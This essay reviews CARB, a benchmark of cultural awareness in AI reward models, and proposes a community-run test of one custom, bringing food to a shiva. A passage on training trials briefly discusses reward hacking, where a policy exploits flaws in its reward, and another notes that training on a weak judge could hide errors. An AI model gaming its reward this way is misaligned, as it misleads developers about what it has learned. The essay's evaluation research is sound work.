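CARB, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, is about culture. Zhang and colleagues built it from 8,576 questions in ten languages, each standing for a culture, and four domains:

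| Domain | Questions | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 2,080 | A guide to world cultures and a collection of cultural statements |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey |
| Language, such as idioms | 2,000 | Language-learning websites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Multilingual collections of toxic text |

Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the right answers by giving a strong language model the relevant reference text. They produced the wrong ones by giving models reference text about another culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China, and discarded any wrong answer that was too similar to the correct reference.

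Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, used as a generative reward model, had the highest average score, 76.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%, and the best scalar model, a version of Skywork, scored 73.0%. Seven of the top ten models were generative. Part of the generative models' lead may come from their instructions to consider cultural awareness, which the scalar models did not receive.

The averages also combine very different results. The highest score was 85.3% in German but 70.4% in Arabic. Reward models did consistently well on safety and worst on values. Everyday knowledge, the domain closest to mourning or fasting customs, makes up only a quarter of the questions.

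### Testing for surface cues

A reward model can choose the correct answer for the wrong reason. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 everyday-knowledge questions from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and edited the correct answers in four ways.

One edit changed the cultural content, for example by replacing collectivism with individualism in an answer about what Chinese people value. The other edits, which were meant to preserve the content, removed the name of the culture, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and little after the others.

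Three of the ten reward models, all among the stronger ones, reacted more to the content than to the surface changes. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes, so some reward models get part of their CARB score by matching words like "Chinese" in the question and answer.

The test is slightly too strict, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. A lower score can be reasonable, because removing a culture's name makes an answer less clear, and someone who asks a question in Chinese usually doesn't want a reply in Spanish. The collectivism example also relies on a generalisation about more than a billion people. A test of a specific custom would be cleaner, because changing "bring food" to "send flowers" in an answer about shiva makes the answer wrong, and members of the community can confirm the error.

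### Does a CARB score predict anything?

A benchmark for reward models is more useful if the reward models that score well on it train better assistants. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same policy. They then evaluated the policies on two sets of open questions about different cultures, BLEnD and OMGEval, using GPT-4o to grade the answers.

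Reward models that scored higher on CARB produced better policies. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (r² > 0.6). M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%, and that relationship was not statistically significant.

The contrast depends heavily on one reward model. It scored 31% on M-RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests an error in how it was run or recorded. Its policy nevertheless did well. Recalculating from the published scores without that model gives quite different figures for M-RewardBench:

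| Share of variation explained (r²) | BLEnD, all 17 | BLEnD, without the outlier | OMGEval, all 17 | OMGEval, without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARB | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| M-RewardBench | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

CARB is still the better predictor, but M-RewardBench has some predictive value. A best-of-16 experiment also supports this. Zhang and colleagues ranked 20 reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the answers they selected, for four policies and three cultural tests. The two rankings correlated at 0.34 to 0.83 for CARB and 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench.

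These results show that CARB can help a developer choose a reward model for general cultural knowledge, but not that it can predict how a policy will handle a particular norm. The tests used to check CARB also have faults. For example, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture* points out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

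Training trials can also fail for reasons unrelated to culture. In another run, Zhang and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the judge. The policy's reward rose for about 100 steps and then fell, while its answers became more random. They call this reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. But that usually keeps the reward rising, so unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation.

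### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues also propose Think-as-Locals to reduce reward models' reliance on surface cues. It trains a generative reward model to write down the standards a local person might use, such as politeness or directness, before it compares two answers.

During training, the model earns one point for a correct verdict and loses one for an incorrect one. It earns an additional reward if its written standards make the correct verdict more probable than it would be without them. This discourages the model from writing standards unrelated to its verdict.

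On CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, the method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.6% to 78.8%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter one from 71.4% to 84.3%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 76.0% without this training. After training, the reward models' scores depended more on cultural content and less on surface features.

Most of the improvement probably came from the training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, another reward model of the same size that reasons in writing, under a comparable setup. Its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, about 3 points below Think-as-Locals. About 15,500 of the roughly 34,700 training comparisons came from the same collection effort as CARB. The model may therefore have learned to recognise answers based on the wrong country's reference text, which would help less with other kinds of mistakes.

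Like step-by-step instructions to a judge, writing down standards can't supply a custom the model has never learned.

### What CARB leaves out

CARB has ten sets of questions, one per language. The Arabic set combines Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture, and the English set combines American and British culture. No set covers South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The benchmark doesn't report results by religion or for any Indigenous people, so a reward model could misjudge every Jewish mourning custom without any effect on its score.

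A subtler limitation is that the wrong answers are too easy to spot. They are built from reference text about another country, so a question about China might be paired with an answer about Mexican customs. Real mistakes are often less obvious. An assistant asked about shiva is unlikely to describe a Mexican funeral, but it may well make the mistake of suggesting flowers. Swapping countries also can't produce a pair that distinguishes two branches of one religion that share a country and a language but disagree about a practice.

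A benchmark can count a minority's practice as a wrong answer, as CARB's own illustration does. Zhang and colleagues ask which festivals Chinese people often celebrate. The right answer is Chinese New Year, and the wrong answers include Thanksgiving and the Feast of Sacrifice (Eid al-Adha), which China's roughly 20 million Muslims celebrate.

The word "often" makes the ranking fair. Chinese New Year is clearly the best answer to a question about Chinese people in general, and an answer that gave only the Feast of Sacrifice would mislead most readers. But the item puts the Feast of Sacrifice, which millions of Chinese people celebrate, in the same category as Thanksgiving, and a reward model passes even if it scores both equally low. A question about a family from the Hui, a largely Muslim people in China, would show whether the model scores the festival highly when it applies.

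Some other items count a reply as wrong even though few people would call it a cultural mistake. In one English example, the user wants to decline a colleague's invitation politely. The right answer includes "I'd love to join another time", while a wrong one includes "maybe I can join next time".

The students who checked CARB received the source material for each question to learn the local facts. They agreed with each other on 72% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones. Their check mainly tests whether an answer matches the source. If the source is outdated or describes only the majority, the students would have little reason to object.

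High agreement among raters does not show that they know the norms they are judging. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agree least when they judge scenarios from their own country, perhaps because they know more of the exceptions. A panel of well-briefed outsiders could therefore look more reliable than a panel of members while knowing less.

### How many questions are enough?

A test of one community often has few questions, so chance has a large effect on the score. For accuracy p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

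1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Number of questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 208 (everyday knowledge in one CARB language) | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

A reward model that scores 70% on 30 questions could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 54%, little better than guessing between two answers, to 86%. Samples this small are common. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of Indian culture with 46 questions from one benchmark and their grasp of Indian etiquette with 29 from another. At 70% accuracy, the margins of error would be about 13 and 17 percentage points. The researchers sensibly looked for the same pattern across four tasks instead of relying on one.

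The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If someone writes five versions of each of 20 questions about shiva, the test has 100 items but may provide little more information than 20 distinct questions would.

Large benchmarks have smaller margins of error, but their overall scores can hide a failure. Suppose 20 of CARB's 8,576 questions concerned one community's mourning customs. A reward model that got all 20 wrong would score only 0.23 points lower than one that got them all right. The margin of error for the whole benchmark is about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice the failure from the overall score.

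Errors can also cancel out in an overall score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred answers with stereotypes about gender and occupation, so a single score made them look more balanced than they were. The paper recommends reporting results by category.

Reporting each norm separately can cause false alarms. If a reward model is 70% accurate on each of 50 norms and a tester uses 30 questions per norm, the lowest of the 50 scores will be around 51% by chance alone. Before announcing a gap, the tester should write new questions about the worst-scoring norm and check whether the model scores low again.

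### Unstable results

Adding more questions doesn't help if the results depend on how the questions are formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They varied the format by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the text of an option. Ideally, people would give the same answers in each format. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

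In another experiment, the models compared job-application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Prompting the models for an explanation before a rating strongly affected some of their apparent cultural preferences.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model produced a ranking when they forced it to favour one country, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time, for every pair among 11 countries. The earlier finding was accurate for its format, but that format did not allow a neutral answer.

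Preference tests usually require a winner, and a scalar reward model almost always scores one of two answers slightly higher, even when members of the community would accept both. A test should therefore include pairs of answers that members consider equally good. If the reward model's scores differ as much on those pairs as on pairs where a norm determines the better answer, the differences are weak evidence that the model has learned the norm.

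Khan and colleagues also found that a few measured values poorly predict a culture's other values, in human survey data as well as in models. A model's good result on Jewish dietary rules is therefore weak evidence that it handles Jewish mourning customs well.

The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make cultural evaluation impossible. They recommend that researchers register their plans before testing, which makes it harder to try several formats and publish the most striking result. They also recommend that researchers try to disprove their own findings.

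### Recognising a norm and explaining it

Many cultural tests use multiple choice because it is easy to mark. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture* also uses open questions. The researchers built 296 questions from Igbo community sources, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. For 59 of them, they compared how often eight models picked the right option with how often the same models could explain the answer in a few sentences.

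Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87% and 2%. None of the other models gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

The answer options may have made the choice easy. One question is about a proverb on sharing, first among the extended family and then within the household. One wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could probably rule that out.

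The size of the difference is uncertain. A single linguist marked all the open answers, and she gave each answer the same mark for accuracy as for cultural richness, which suggests that the two scales measured the same thing. The models are also old. But a strict marker alone could not explain a difference of 70 points or more.

Multiple-choice tests are closer to how reward models are used than to how assistants are used, because a reward model has to choose between answers. But a reward model that catches obvious mistakes may miss the subtler ones that a capable policy makes, so the wrong answers in a test should come from the policy that the developer intends to tune.

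### When the judge has the same gap

Testers often use another AI model to mark open-ended answers. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the linguist both marked the same 1,238 answers. They agreed closely on language quality, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On cultural accuracy the score was below 0.12, and Gemini's marks were too high.

Such a judge can make a serious problem look minor. If an assistant breaks a custom in 40% of its answers and the judge recognises only a quarter of those mistakes, the reported rate would be 10%. If a developer then trained the assistant on the judge's marks, the reported rate could fall to zero while three-quarters of the original mistakes remained.

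Besides giving the judge the norm in writing, testers can limit what it marks. Yuan and colleagues instructed their judge to assess only whether the action an answer finally recommends would be appropriate in that situation, which makes it harder for a polished answer to earn points for style. With both methods, community members still have to write the norm and check a sample of the marks.

### Community-run evaluation

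In a community-run evaluation, members choose which norms are tested, write or approve the questions, and decide what counts as a good answer. The Igbo study came close to this. Native speakers checked every question for accuracy and cultural fit, and the team changed or removed questions they couldn't agree on. That made the answers more dependable, but it probably also excluded customs that differ between towns.

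Community members can also judge how an assistant affects real work. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 people in India to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. An AI model suggested wording as they wrote. Suggestions from both Indian and international models made the writing more Western or more exotic. A multiple-choice test could not have found this, because the suggestions were usable English and may have contained no factual mistakes.

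Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them. But as with private preference data, outsiders have to trust the community organisation. It would help if the organisation published its selection rules, the number of people involved and how often they disagreed.

If ten members each judge 200 pairs at two minutes a pair, the work takes about 67 hours. Developers save that labour when they use an AI judge, so it seems reasonable to expect them to pay for it when members do the judging.

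### A protocol for one community and one norm

Members of several synagogues in one city might want to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses that follow their custom of bringing food to a shiva and not sending flowers.

Six members first write down the custom and its exceptions, such as a family that has asked for donations instead. They then write 100 separate questions. Half mention shiva, and half give only a clue, such as a funeral at a synagogue. For each question, the developer's model drafts one answer recommending food and another recommending flowers, and the members edit each pair until the two answers match in length, warmth and detail.

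The members also write a second version of each question, about a bereaved family that would welcome flowers and has asked people not to bring food. The flowers answer is now better. Both answers keep the same wording, so differences in style can't explain a change in their ranking.

Ten other community members check the pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them or which answer the writers prefer. They may also choose "both fine", "both wrong" or "it depends on the family". A pair counts towards the main result if at least eight of the ten choose the same answer. The writers replace badly worded pairs, but report real disagreements separately instead of deleting them. Ten people from outside the community judge the same pairs, which shows how often people relying on ordinary courtesy choose the wrong answer.

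**Comparing the scores.** The reward model scores both answers to both versions of every question. The effect of the custom is

(r_food − r_flowers, shiva) − (r_food − r_flowers, other family)

If food scores 0.6 and flowers 1.4 in the shiva version, the difference is −0.8. If they score 0.2 and 1.5 in the other version, the difference is −1.3, and the effect of the context is +0.5. The context has shifted the scores in the right direction, but not enough to put food first. An effect near zero would suggest that the context makes no difference to the reward model.

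For a generative reward model, the testers also swap the order of the answers and use two versions of the instructions. They fix all these choices in advance.

Next, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 50 new questions. For each question, members grade one random answer and the one that the reward model scores highest, without knowing which is which. Comparing the grades shows whether the reward improves or worsens the advice a user would receive.

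**Deciding what counts as a gap.** Before the test, the members agree that an acceptable reward model should rank at least 90% of the shiva pairs correctly. If it gets 70 out of 100 right, the 95% range is about 61% to 79%, well below the target, so the model has a reward gap. If it gets 86 right, the range is about 79% to 93%, which includes the target, so the result is inconclusive and the members need to write more pairs.

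Evaluators also look at the other version of the questions. A reward model that fails both versions may be bad at judging condolence advice in general. One that passes the shiva version but fails the other may just give higher scores to answers that mention food.

To find out whether there is also a coverage gap, someone has to search the preference dataset for comparisons that turn on the custom and find out who judged them. The two results together suggest what to do:

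| Shiva pairs | Competent judgements in the dataset | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Few or none | Add comparisons and test again |
| Fails | Many | Check whether other annotators outvoted them, and examine the underlying language model |
| Passes | Few or none | Repeat the test when the model changes, since nothing in the preference data supports the result |
| Passes | Many | No sign of a gap for this custom |

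Adding comparisons is also the best way to test whether a shortage of them caused the reward model's poor performance on shiva. The developer can train one copy of the model with several hundred new judgements about shiva and another with the same number about unrelated subjects. If only the first copy improves on shiva pairs that neither copy was trained on, the shortage was probably responsible.

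The members publish the custom, its exceptions, the number of pairs, the disagreements, the scores and a few example pairs. They keep the remaining pairs, the judges' names and any details about real families private. If the reward model is public, the members can run it on their own computer. If it isn't, an independent tester can hold the pairs and have access to the model, under a contract that forbids the developer from training on the pairs.

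This works for shiva because the community is happy to explain the custom. For a restricted ceremony, the pairs should test only whether a model refers users to the right people, and only with the community's agreement. Community members should also be able to withdraw the pairs later, which is much easier than withdrawing training data because no model has learned from them.
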